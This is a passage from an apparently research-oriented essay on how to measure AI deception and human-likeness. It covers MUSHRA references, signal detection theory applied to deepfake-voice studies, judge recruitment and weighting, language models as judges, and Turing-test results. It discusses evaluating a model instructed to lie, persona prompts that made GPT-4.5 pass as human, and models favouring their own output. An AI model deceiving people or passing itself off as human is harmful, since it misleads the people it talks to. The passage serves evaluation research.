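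With both changes, the best synthesiser came within 3 points of the human in Hindi, 5 in Tamil and about 1 in English. Varadhan and colleagues consider the combined version the most reliable because its scores reflect how close the systems came in blind pairs. But they had refined the scoring formula over several months, guided partly by practitioners' intuitions, so its agreement with the blind pairs is not entirely independent evidence.

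The combined version also left some problems unsolved. The blind pairs had put StyleTTS 2 above the Tamil speaker, but no version of the test did. In Hindi, the muffled recordings scored 88.45 and the clean ones 88.63, so the missing treble barely affected the scores. Every average in the Hindi and Tamil tests except the Tamil anchor's was above 80, in the range where the ITU warns that results may be invalid.

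### Which reference for a deception test?

To apply these ideas to deception, suppose judges read answers to factual questions and rate from 0 to 100 how honest the writer seems. The system under test is a model instructed to lie.

A labelled reference would ruin a deception test, because a judge who can see an honest answer to the same question, labelled as honest, can tell that any answer contradicting it is false. Hiding the label helps only a little, because two contradictory answers side by side show that at least one is wrong. *MUSHRA-1S* argues for a reference because listeners otherwise miss output that sounds excellent but is incorrect. In a deception test, that mistake is what researchers want to measure, so they have to withhold the true answer from the judges.

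Each judge should therefore see only one answer to each question, with honest answers mixed in unmarked. This loses the side-by-side comparison that makes MUSHRA sensitive. The researchers could show a labelled honest answer to a different question, but that would encourage judges to score other answers by how closely they match it. If the labelled answer were short and cautious, judges might mark down a long, confident answer for its style without noticing anything false.

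The choice of hidden reference determines what the result means. In a hypothetical test, the lying model averages 70, the same model scores 72 when it answers honestly, honest people score 85, and skilled human liars score 60.

| Hidden reference | Lying model's score relative to it | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model (72) | −2 | Lying hardly makes the model less believable |
| Honest person (85) | −15 | Judges trust the lying model less than an honest person |
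| Skilled human liar (60) | +10 | The model is a more believable liar than a skilled person |

A laboratory could truthfully publish any one of these rows, but the second would reassure readers and the third would alarm them.

The honest model is the best reference for isolating the effect of lying, since both sets of answers come from the same system. But if judges distrust everything the model writes, a lying version can match the honest one without being very believable. Comparing the lying model with an honest person mixes the effect of lying with the effect of sounding like a machine. In this example, 13 of the 15 points separate the honest model from the honest person, so it would be wrong to treat the whole gap as evidence that judges noticed the lies.

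Comparing the model with a skilled human liar helps show whether it is more dangerous than a con artist. But the result depends heavily on which liar the researchers hire, and there is no reason to treat that person's score as the highest possible.

Including all three would be better if the budget allows, preferably with the same people writing both the honest and the dishonest human answers. The researchers could then compare how many points people and the model lose by lying. Here people lose 25 points and the model only 2, a difference that none of the three rows shows.

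The anchor should be a clumsy deceiver, for example one that contradicts itself or dodges the question. The Hindi result is a reason to take care in making it. An honest answer full of spelling mistakes might not work as a low anchor, because judges could easily find it trustworthy. A pilot should confirm that judges rate the anchor low, and the instructions should not mention that one of the writers is a clumsy liar.

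### Excluding judges who doubt the reference

MUSHRA's exclusion rule works for codecs because the hidden reference and the labelled one are the same recording. A listener who marks the hidden copy down has failed to recognise it. If a codec were perfect, a good listener would give both its output and the hidden reference 100 and stay in the test. An honest answer in a deception test is not a copy of anything the judge has seen, so requiring judges to give it at least 90 assumes part of what the test is meant to measure.

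Suppose a lying model is as believable as an honest person, who serves as the hidden reference, but their styles differ. Out of 100 judges, 50 prefer the person's style and always give the person 95 and the model 75. The other 50 prefer the model's style and reverse the scores. Both average 85. The MUSHRA rule excludes the second group because they rate the reference below 90, and the remaining judges give the person a lead of 20 points. The exclusion rule created this lead by removing every judge who preferred the model's style.

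The MANGO data contain a milder version of this effect. As Varadhan and colleagues raised the minimum score listeners had to give the Hindi reference, the reference's average went up and the synthesisers' averages went down, but the ranking stayed the same. The human recordings averaged below 90 in both languages, so the standard rule would probably have removed many listeners.

The rule could also make a model look more deceptive than it is. It excludes judges who doubt honest people, and some of those judges are suspicious of everybody. Without them, the panel is more trusting and will probably believe more of the lies too.

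Lechler and colleagues use a looser rule for online participants. They disqualify anyone who fails more than 20% of the questions, and a listener fails a question by rating the anchor above the hidden reference or by giving identical scores to everything except the anchor. A listener can therefore prefer a system to the reference without failing. But if the systems were indistinguishable from the reference, identical scores would be the correct response. The training also requires participants to rank the reference highest, which teaches them the result that the test is supposed to measure.

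The ITU's BS.1116 says that excluding listeners for disagreeing with the average is "never justifiable". When every system seems flawless, it recommends adding trials with flaws that experts are known to hear and inexpert listeners are known to miss. If the listeners catch those flaws, their failure to find any in the systems is evidence that the systems have few or no audible flaws.

In a deception test, the equivalent would be lies of medium difficulty that careful judges caught in a pilot and careless ones missed. Researchers would screen judges only on these lies and ignore how they rated the honest reference. A judge who passed might still miss some kinds of lies, since someone good at spotting contradictions in a story may have no way to notice an invented statistic.

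## Forced choices: separating ability from suspicion

In a forced-choice test, the judge must pick one of a fixed set of answers, such as "real" or "fake", instead of giving a rating, and the researcher marks the answer right or wrong. A judge who is unsure will lean towards one answer, so the percentage of correct answers depends on both that bias and what the judge can hear. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of how people decide under uncertainty, separates the two.

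### Three kinds of trial

In a yes/no trial, the judge hears one clip and says whether it is fake. This resembles an ordinary phone call, where the listener has nothing to compare the voice with. This format is also the most affected by suspicion, since a judge who trusts nobody will call every clip fake.

*Beyond the Benchmark* uses two-alternative trials. Each has exactly one real clip and one fake, so general suspicion makes no difference.

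In an ABX trial, the judge hears two different clips, A and B, then a copy of one of them, X, and says which one it matches. The judge doesn't need to know what a fake sounds like, so ABX tests whether people can hear any difference at all. It would be awkward to use with text, because anyone can match an exact copy of a written answer. X would have to be a new answer by one of the two writers. Judges who matched it correctly would show that they could tell the writers apart, but not that they knew which one was lying.

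### Hits, false alarms and two numbers

The fakes are the signal that the judge is trying to detect. The hit rate, H, is the share of fakes that the judge calls fake, so the fooling rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of real clips that the judge calls fake.

The theory assumes that each clip gives the judge an impression of fakeness that can be measured on a single scale. Fakes score higher on average, but impressions vary, so the scores for real and fake clips form two overlapping bell curves. The judge sets a threshold and calls any clip above it fake. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but also mislabels more real clips.

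The function z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Two formulas then describe the judge:

d-prime = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is zero for a judge who can't tell real from fake. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The judge leans towards "fake" when c is negative and towards "real" when it is positive.

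Suppose one judge catches 84% of the fakes but calls 50% of the real clips fake. A second judge catches 50% of the fakes and calls 16% of the real clips fake. Both have a d-prime of about 1 and both are right 67% of the time. They differ only in c, which is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. Yet the fooling rate is 16% with the first judge and 50% with the second, so the same voices look about three times as deceptive when the second judge rates them.

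In a two-alternative trial, the judge compares two impressions, and the difference between them varies √2 times as much as either one alone, so d-prime = √2 × z(proportion correct). A judge with a d-prime of 1 and no leaning toward either answer gets 69% right in yes/no trials and 76% in two-alternative trials. In ABX trials, the same judge could decide which of A and B is fake (76% correct), decide separately whether X is fake (69%), and match the two. The match is correct if both decisions are right or both are wrong, which happens about 60% of the time. Percentages from different formats are therefore comparable only after conversion to d-prime.

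*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies the same calculation to conversations, using d-prime to measure how well people distinguished AI teammates from human ones. The researchers slightly adjusted rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. They also excluded "not sure" answers, which probably overstates participants' ability because they could avoid judging the hardest cases.

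The formulas for d-prime and c assume that the two curves are equally wide. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) reports a case where this assumption seems to fail. The researchers had 31 airport security officers search X-ray images of bags, sometimes with instructions to report prohibited items more readily than usual. Under those instructions d-prime fell, although the officers' eyesight and training were the same. This may be because some prohibited items are much harder to spot than others, which makes the curve for bags containing them wider. A related measure, d_a, allows for unequal widths, and it stayed constant when the researchers set the curve for harmless bags at 0.6 times the width of the curve for bags with prohibited items.

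Fake voices from different synthesisers probably vary too in how hard they are to detect, and so do lies on different subjects. Judges who have only become more suspicious could therefore seem to have lost some ability.

### The same game in 2021 and 2026

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, by Nicolas Müller and Wei Herng Choong, uses data from a listening game on a public website. Each round plays one clip, which is real or fake with equal probability. The player can replay it before deciding, and then the site reveals the answer. The researchers collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people on real recordings and on fakes from 138 systems. They compared the results with those in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021), which used the same game with 472 players and fakes from 13 systems.

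Accuracy on fakes had hardly changed since 2021, while accuracy on real speech had fallen by 8.6 points. Müller and Choong conclude that people increasingly distrust genuine speech but have not become worse at hearing the signs of synthesis.

Signal detection theory suggests a more complicated interpretation. The paper does not report d-prime or c, but both can be calculated from its pooled rates. The table also shows what would have happened if only d-prime or only c had changed.

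| | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| 2026 if only suspicion had changed | 80.3% | 35.9% | 1.21 | −0.25 |
| 2026 if only discrimination had changed | 67.7% | 32.3% | 0.92 | 0.00 |

If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught slightly fewer than before. Curves of unequal width can't explain this, because lowering a threshold never reduces hits while increasing false alarms. Measured by d_a, with the ratio of 0.6 from baggage screening, discrimination fell from about 1.18 to 0.94. The drop in discrimination alone would have cut accuracy on real speech by 5 points, more than half of the observed 8.6.

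This also explains why the fooling rate rose only from 27% to 29%. Worse discrimination alone would have raised it to 32%, but the players' greater suspicion offset part of that increase.

Pooling may exaggerate the drop in d-prime. If two judges each have a d-prime of 1.2, but one is trusting (c = 0.6) and the other suspicious (c = −0.6), their combined hit and false-alarm rates give a d-prime of only 1.0. If players in 2026 differed more in how suspicious they were, some of the apparent loss of discrimination is an artefact of pooling. Calculating d-prime for each player and then averaging would avoid this problem. Müller and Choong have released the 2026 data, in which each player has an identifying code.

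### Did the listeners change, or the clips?

Some of the 2026 fakes were much better, so a lower d-prime doesn't mean that people's hearing got worse. Fakes from commercial services fooled players most often. Players caught only 65.9% of fakes from autoregressive language models, which generate speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text. They caught 75.4% from older sequence-to-sequence systems and 76.8% from systems that use flow matching, another recent technique. Müller and Choong acknowledge that the stable average hides these differences.

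But better fakes explain only part of the decline. Players caught 74.9% of the fakes from what the researchers call legacy architectures, slightly more than the 2021 average. Combined with the new false-alarm rate, that gives a d-prime of about 1.03, compared with 1.21 in 2021. The rise in false alarms on real clips therefore also needs explaining.

The real clips had also changed. In 2021 they all came from one research collection, ASVspoof 2019. In 2026 they came from three others, including LJSpeech, in which a single woman reads aloud. *Better Be Computer or I'm Dumb* (Warren, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) found, with 1,212 listeners, that some recordings of people sound more artificial than others. The majority of three listeners per clip mistook 23% of the LJSpeech recordings for computer speech, but only 3% of recordings of celebrities from YouTube. The fakes in the two sets also differed,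 so the recordings may not account for the whole gap.

Better fakes can also make listeners trust the same real recordings less. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 40 human voices to two groups of 50 people. The group that heard them mixed with generic AI voices judged 81% of the human voices to be human, compared with only 62% for the group that heard them mixed with clones of the same speakers.

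The clones made the voices much harder to tell apart but hardly changed how suspicious people were. d-prime fell from 1.30 in the first group to 0.10 in the second. With "fake" as the signal, c was 0.38 in the first group and 0.29 in the second, so both groups leaned towards "human". People who can't tell the voices apart will reject many real ones even if they are no more distrustful than before. The fall in accuracy on real speech since 2021 could partly have the same cause.

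The way the game chooses fakes also complicates the comparison. To avoid wasting rounds on obvious fakes, it gives each system a weight of 1 − accuracy/(1 + ε), where accuracy is the share of that system's fakes that players have caught so far and ε is a small constant (0.03 in 2021). A system that players catch 95% of the time gets a weight of 0.08, and one they catch 55% of the time gets 0.47, so the second appears six times as often. The average accuracy on fakes therefore gives more weight to the hardest systems, and how much more depends on which systems are available. The game doesn't weight real clips this way. If it had drawn the fakes evenly, players would have caught more of them and c would have been more negative in both years, so the value of zero for 2021 doesn't prove that listeners were neutral that year.

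The 2026 players also had less practice. The 2021 analysis excluded anyone who had played fewer than ten rounds, while the 2026 analysis required only five, and players averaged about 32 judgments in 2021 and 20 in 2026. Accuracy rises over roughly the first 20 rounds, so this probably lowered the 2026 scores a little. Players with fewer rounds also had less chance to learn from the feedback that half of the clips were real.

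Playing the 2021 clips to new listeners would help settle the matter. Lancaster University's *Speech editions* (2026) does something similar in a public quiz that uses clips from ASVspoof 2019. By July 2026 the average score was 69.8%. But the university publishes only total scores, and the share of fakes varies from player to player, so outsiders can't tell whether the errors were missed fakes or human speech judged to be fake.

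Other recent results make a general rise in suspicion harder to believe. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 adults aged 18 to 30 on the human voices and clones that Lavan and colleagues had used. They were right 54% of the time, with a d-prime of 0.20 and a slight lean towards "real". In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), listeners were correct on 67.4% of real clips and 60.8% of clones, which gives a c of about +0.09, also a slight lean towards "real". None of these studies repeated an earlier test, so they can't rule out a change over time, but they suggest that the lean towards "fake" in the 2026 game was not universal.

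### Machines and other yardsticks

The automatic detector was 94.5% accurate overall in the 2026 game, but only 83.7% accurate on autoregressive systems and 84.7% on diffusion systems, which build speech by gradually removing noise.

The apparent stability since 2021 also calls for some caution. Müller and colleagues reported that their simple detector, which scored about 95%, had exploited a flaw in the collection, where the silence in a clip revealed whether it was real. After they trimmed the silence at the ends of the clips, a more advanced detector performed about as well as people did. The 2026 detector was a different model tested on different clips, so its similar score does not show that detection has kept pace with synthesis.

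Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, reports an average accuracy of 55.5% overall and 62% for audio. The audio figure comes from only eight results, and its interval runs from 38% to 83%. The researchers last searched for papers in October 2024, so the average mostly reflects how people performed against older systems. It also combines studies with different formats and shares of fakes.

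Their second estimate, based on odds ratios, is that people have a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake. This could be consistent with an accuracy above 50% if participants tended to answer "real" and so did better on genuine items than on fakes. The two estimates come from somewhat different sets of results, so this is only a possible explanation.

### What judges expect

Suppose two laboratories test the same lying model with equally able judges, whose d-prime is 1. The first tells its judges that half of the answers are false, and the second tells its judges that one in ten is false. Each judge tries to be right as often as possible, so the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the ratio of true to false answers, divided by d-prime. The criterion is zero in the first laboratory, where the judges miss 31% of the false answers, and ln(9), or about 2.2, in the second, where they miss 96%.

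The second group is judging sensibly. When only one statement in ten is false, weak evidence is rarely enough to justify calling a statement false, so they are right 90% of the time, about as often as if they had called everything true. Real judges may not shift as far as the formula implies they should, but the direction of the shift is well established in other fields. Sterchi and colleagues cite experiments in which people searching X-ray images had fewer hits and fewer false alarms when prohibited items were rare. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, describe such a shift as one suspected reason that people miss fake IDs when few are in circulation. Instructions and payments for correct answers can also move the criterion.

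Judges who aren't told the share of fakes may still assume an even split and try to balance their answers. Warren and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the share randomly from listener to listener. They also avoided the word "deepfake", which they thought would bias people. Their listeners leaned towards "human" on all three collections. Groups can lean differently even when the share is fixed. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), each participant judged 15 real and 15 manipulated clips, and deaf and hard-of-hearing participants said "fake" 56.1% of the time, compared with 49.1% for hearing participants.

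A warning that fakes are present may spread suspicion without improving detection. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) told one group that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6% chose the fake alone, compared with the 20% expected from picking one video at random, and nearly half chose more than one video. The unwarned groups were asked instead whether anything seemed out of the ordinary, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the warning. But Lewis and colleagues cite earlier work in which a general warning about deepfakes increased disbelief in both real and fake videos.

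Erscoi and Kinnunen tested subtler cues on their 47 listeners, who acted as moderators for a fictitious social media platform. Some read that they were evaluating a promising technology, and others read that a malicious group was targeting users. Before each clip, listeners saw either pleasant or unpleasant pictures. A random half of the clips carried the label "This originates from a verified source", whether or not they were genuine. None of the three cues had a significant main effect on detection or quality ratings.

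Those results don't show that framing is harmless. People who read the warning marked about 2 percentage points less of the synthetic speech than the others, but the uncertainty ranges from roughly 11 points less to 8 points more. The researchers also suspect that asking people to look for synthetic speech had already made everyone suspicious, so the cues had little further effect.

However, listeners marked only 19% of the synthetic speech and 7% of the authentic speech, which corresponds to a c of about +1.2 and suggests considerable reluctance to mark anything. The task may have encouraged this, because marking a passage takes more effort than leaving it alone. This reluctance also casts doubt on the finding that listeners did worse than chance on fully synthetic clips. They marked 8.3% of the speech in those clips, far below 50%, but only 3.6% of the speech in fully authentic clips. Those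 pooled rates give a d-prime of about 0.4, which is poor but better than guessing. When judges highlight suspicious passages, in speech or in text, the rate at which they mark genuine material is therefore a better baseline than 50%.

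## Choosing, training and weighting the judges

A d-prime depends as much on the people who took the test as on the clips they heard, so researchers have to decide whom to recruit, how many judges they need, and how to combine verdicts from people who differ in skill and strictness.

### Experts and the public

For tests of audio systems with barely audible flaws, the ITU accepts only listeners who are expert at detecting such flaws, and it considers this expertise more important the better the systems are. It does not primarily intend the results to apply to the general public. If experts in a quiet room hear no difference, there is probably little to hear. Untrained listeners may miss a difference that exists, but if they do, much of the public will probably miss it too.

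According to Fora Soft, a software company, most video-quality tests use untrained viewers because such viewers represent the real audience.

In its general guidance on sound quality, ITU (2019) still prefers experts, despite the objection that they may be too critical. It reasons that some ordinary listeners become experts after living with a flaw for long enough, so an expert panel gives an early indication of what the public will eventually notice. That makes sense for a codec that stays in use for years, but it is less convincing for AI systems, because developers replace them often and the flaws change before the public has had much practice at noticing them.

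Expertise is also specific to particular kinds of flaw. ITU (2023) recommends experts who know the flaws they are likely to hear, because this makes a test more sensitive and reduces the number of trials. In a test of written lies, a chemist may catch a false claim about chemistry without noticing that a machine wrote it, while a person who edits chatbot text all day may recognize the machine's writing but miss the false claim.

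### What practice does

The ITU has listeners train before a test, preferably in small groups that discuss the flaws they hear. It says this can turn some initially poor listeners into experts. The listening game in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* revealed the answer after every round but produced a smaller gain. Players were right 67.0% of the time in their first five rounds, compared with 71.0% for those who had played more than 15. Accuracy levelled off after about 20 rounds.

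Some of that gain may reflect which players continued, since only 136 of the 1,768 were left by round 50. Feedback can also raise accuracy by reducing bias, without making players better at hearing the difference between real and fake. A player with a d-prime of 1.2 and a strong bias towards answering "real" (c = 0.6) is right 69% of the time, and would be right 73% of the time with the same d-prime and no bias.

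Long experience seems to matter much more, at least for text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine freelancers to label articles as human or AI-written. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model had written the rest under the same titles. Four of the freelancers never used language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They called 56.7% of the AI articles AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. The other five, who often used models for writing and editing, called 92.7% of the AI articles and 3.3% of the human ones AI-written. These pooled rates give a d-prime of about 0.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the second.

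Nobody received feedback, so the five experts must have acquired their skill elsewhere. They recognised particular words that models overuse, such as "crucial", while the inexperienced judges suspected any fancy word. The inexperienced judges also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse is true. They still rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experts' 4.39.

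The majority vote of the five experts was wrong on only one of 300 articles, even though some had been paraphrased or rewritten to sound human. But one expert, who had caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, caught only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the o1-Pro articles rewritten to sound human. This expert had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. A test with that judge alone would have suggested that AI text had become undetectable, but the majority vote caught all the rewritten articles.

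Five people are too few to establish how common the skill is, and the models they judged date from 2024. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) also gives a reason not to treat chatbot use as the relevant experience. It reuses conversations from an experiment with 284 people, in which frequent chatbot users were not consistently better at telling people from machines. The two results may be compatible, because Russell and colleagues' inexperienced group included people who used models for other purposes. The skill may come from spending hours correcting a model's prose.

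### How many judges are enough?

Even trained judges often disagree. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, analysed archived scores that about 80 trained raters gave to 140 English speeches, most of them by learners. For fluency, the reliability of a single rater was 0.371, which means, roughly, that 37% of the variation in one rater's scores came from differences between speeches that the raters agreed on, and the rest from individual taste and chance.

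Averaging helps because the agreed part stays the same while the rest partly cancels. With k raters, the unwanted variation shrinks from 1 − r to (1 − r)/k, where r is the reliability of one rater. The reliability of the average is then r divided by r + (1 − r)/k, which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of k raters = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.371, five raters give a reliability of 1.855/2.484, or about 0.75, and 20 raters give about 0.92. All 80 give 0.98, which matches the figure Uehara reports. The last 60 raters therefore add much less reliability than the first 20.

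These numbers measure agreement, and judges can agree on something false. Suppose that of the 37% of variation that raters share, 20 points reflect how honest an answer is and 17 reflect a shared prejudice in favour of confident prose. If the two are unrelated, one judge's ratings correlate 0.45 with honesty, and the average of 20 judges correlates 0.70. An infinite panel would be perfectly reliable but reach only 0.73, because averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that all the judges share. The native English speakers who rated machine-processed American voices as more natural than real Japanese speakers probably shared such a bias, and recruiting more of them would have made their average rating more precise without correcting the error.

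The number of judges needed also depends on the setting. Fora Soft reports that ITU's video standard calls for about 35 viewers in an uncontrolled setting to match the sensitivity of 15 in a laboratory.

### Strict and lenient judges

Uehara's reliability figure doesn't include differences in how strict the raters are. These differences don't affect the ranking when every rater scores every speech, because a strict rater lowers all the scores equally. But if a strict judge rates one model's answers and a lenient judge rates another's, the second model may look more convincing only because its judge was lenient.

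The simplest correction is to estimate each judge's strictness and remove it from their ratings. *ZREC: Robust Recovery of Mean and Percentile Opinion Scores* describes how an ITU recommendation does this. Researchers average the differences between a judge's ratings and the mean opinion scores (MOS) of the same stimuli, then subtract that average from each of the judge's ratings. A judge who gives 2, 3 and 3 to stimuli with MOS of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.5 is one point too low on average, so the corrected ratings are 3, 4 and 4.

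If every judge has rated every stimulus, these corrections cancel out in the MOS, though they reduce the scatter around it. They change the ranking only when judges have rated different stimuli. The judges then need some stimuli in common, because otherwise nobody can tell a strict judge from one who happened to receive bad answers.

*A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) also allows for erratic judges. In its model, a rating is the sum of the stimulus's true quality, the judge's bias and a random error whose typical size differs between judges. Steadier judges get more weight, so if one judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and another's 1.0, the first gets four times the weight of the second. ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023) includes a method of this type.

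Such weighting could backfire in a deception test. Suppose nine judges believe an invented fact about chemistry and a tenth, a chemist, does not. Because the nine agree, over many such items the model would rate them as steady and the chemist as erratic. Researchers who want to know whether anyone can detect the lies should instead weight judges by their accuracy on a separate set of known lies. If the aim is to estimate how much of the public would believe the lies, the chemist should get the same weight as every other judge.

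For verdicts in categories, such as "honest" or "lying", many-facet Rasch models serve a similar purpose. In the simplest version, the log-odds that a judge accepts an answer equal the answer's convincingness minus the judge's severity. A judge of severity 0 accepts an answer with a convincingness of 1 about 73% of the time, and a judge of severity 1 accepts it half the time. Researchers can add further terms, or facets, for factors such as topic difficulty. However, severity is only relative, because analysts usually set the panel's average to zero. An overly trusting panel therefore looks the same as a well-balanced one unless researchers also check its verdicts against the ground truth.

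### Many verdicts from one judge

Ten judges who each give a hundred verdicts provide less information about the public than a thousand judges who give one each. A judge who believes that machines never make spelling mistakes will apply that belief to all hundred verdicts. As with MOS ratings, treating the verdicts as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. A simple remedy is to calculate one score per judge and estimate the uncertainty from how much those scores vary.

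*Beyond pass or fail* (2026) avoids the problem by giving each participant a single trial. The participant reads a short story and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by an AI, and picks the human's answer or the AI's, depending on the instructions. This design needs many participants, and one verdict shows almost nothing about how strict a judge is or how judges learn. Verdicts on the same pair of answers are also still related, since nearly every judge will recognize a clumsy AI answer.

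### Careless and tired judges

Online workers earn the same whether they judge carefully or click at random. Suppose attentive judges catch 84% of fakes and call 16% of real clips fake, for a d-prime of 2. If a fifth of the panel clicks at random, the pooled d-prime falls to about 1.5 and the fooling rate, the share of fakes judged real, rises from 16% to 23%.

An attention check is an item that anyone paying attention will get right, such as a clip in which the speaker tells the listener which button to press. A faint synthetic glitch would be a bad check because it would also exclude attentive people who couldn't hear it. The ITU recommends repeating some stimuli in MUSHRA tests to see whether listeners rate them the same way twice. Russell and colleagues required a paragraph of explanation with every verdict, partly because crowd workers in earlier research had spent only a few seconds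 on long texts.

Strict checks can screen out distracted people, and a panel without any may underestimate how often a scam works. Somebody who half-listens to a phone call while cooking is a realistic target.

Conscientious judges get tired too. For tests of small audio flaws, the ITU limits a session to 20 to 30 minutes, or about 10 to 15 trials, followed by a rest at least as long as the session. Participants in the experiment behind *Inverse Turing Bench* completed eight five-minute conversations, or 40 minutes of talking excluding breaks. Chatting may be less tiring than listening for a faint distortion, but researchers should still randomise the order of the systems so that judges don't always assess the same one when they are tired.

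### Language models as judges

General-purpose chatbots have often done badly as substitutes for a human panel, though they cost little and don't get bored. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports that seven chatbots identified three AI participants across 98 tests. That count alone doesn't measure their ability to tell AI from humans, because it leaves out how often they labelled humans as AI. If each test contained one AI participant, the hit rate would be 3%. D-prime would then be zero if the chatbots also labelled 3% of the humans as AI, but about 1.2 if they mislabelled only one human in a thousand. In the second case, the low hit rate would reflect a strong bias towards answering "human".

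Other studies did compare models with people. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models judged spoken dialogues and averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 73% for human judges. The best model reached 63%. Several models called nearly everything human, while another was strongly biased toward answering "machine", so some of their errors came from a poorly set criterion. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and models shared four-member chat rooms and tried to identify the humans. The models were consistently less accurate than the people, and accuracy was similar across model families. Newer models may do better.

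Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram, a commercial detector built to identify AI-written text, almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse. On the hardest articles in Russell and colleagues' study, Pangram caught 90% of the AI texts and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, caught 7%. Giving GPT-4o a guide based on the human experts' explanations didn't help. Even simple classifiers can beat people after training on a specific task. Antipov (2026), in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*, describes an experiment in which such classifiers recognised 80% of computer-generated eye movements and human judges recognised 50%.

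To estimate how often the public would be wrong, an automatic judge must make the same mistakes as the public, on the same items and in the same direction. High accuracy therefore does not make a detector a good substitute for people. Researchers would have to compare the automatic judge's verdicts with human ones, and repeat the comparison when the system under test changes.

Adding more models helps less than one might hope. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 conference papers. Together, they agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would, and they failed to mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that people had found. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

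The choice of model matters too, because models tend to favour their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability does not reduce this tendency and can worsen it. If the tendency extends to false answers, a laboratory that asks a model to rate its own lies could overestimate how convincing people would find them.

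## Conversation tests of passing as human

In a Turing test, the judge helps create the stimulus, whereas a judge who hears a clip or reads an article receives a finished one. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the best-known version in 1950. The judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and then says which is the human. This is a two-alternative forced choice with a chance level of 50%, and the stimulus is a pair of conversations that depend on the judge's questions.

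In a conversation test, a judge who finds an answer suspiciously smooth can ask a follow-up question or type nonsense to see how the witness responds, which someone who only reads the answers cannot do. The drawback is that no two judges see the same item. When dozens of people hear the same clip in a listening test, researchers can distinguish a difficult clip from a careless listener. But each conversation happens only once, so a wrong verdict may reflect a convincing machine, poor questions, or a human witness who gave dull answers.

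### Jones and Bergen's test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers. Each person played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen, had up to five minutes, and never learned whether the verdict was right. The analysis covers 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

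One prompt told the models to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave them background such as recent news. A longer prompt also gave them a persona: an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven models. For comparison, they included OpenAI's older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table adds the judges' d-prime, calculated from the rounded rates with the formula for two-alternative trials.

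| Machine witness | Chosen as the human | Judges' d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | −0.87 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | −0.21 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 1.14 |

The persona prompt doubled the rate at which judges took GPT-4.5 for human, to 73%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that requires. The 73% therefore measures the combined capacity of the model and the people who wrote its prompt.

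ELIZA served as an anchor. Judges usually recognised it as a machine, which shows that the test could detect a difference. But some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude, so even the anchor had a trait that could make it seem human.

Jones and Bergen later ran a 15-minute version with 205 online workers and 396 games. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5, which judges chose as the human 59% of the time. LLaMa scored 56% and ELIZA 17%, down from 65% and 27% among online workers in the five-minute test. Jones and Bergen conclude that the original result does not depend on time pressure. The two drops could each be due to chance, but both would be expected if the extra time helped the judges. GPT-5's result is weak evidence about whether newer models are better at imitation, since both the model and the time limit had changed.

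### Why 73% is not indistinguishability

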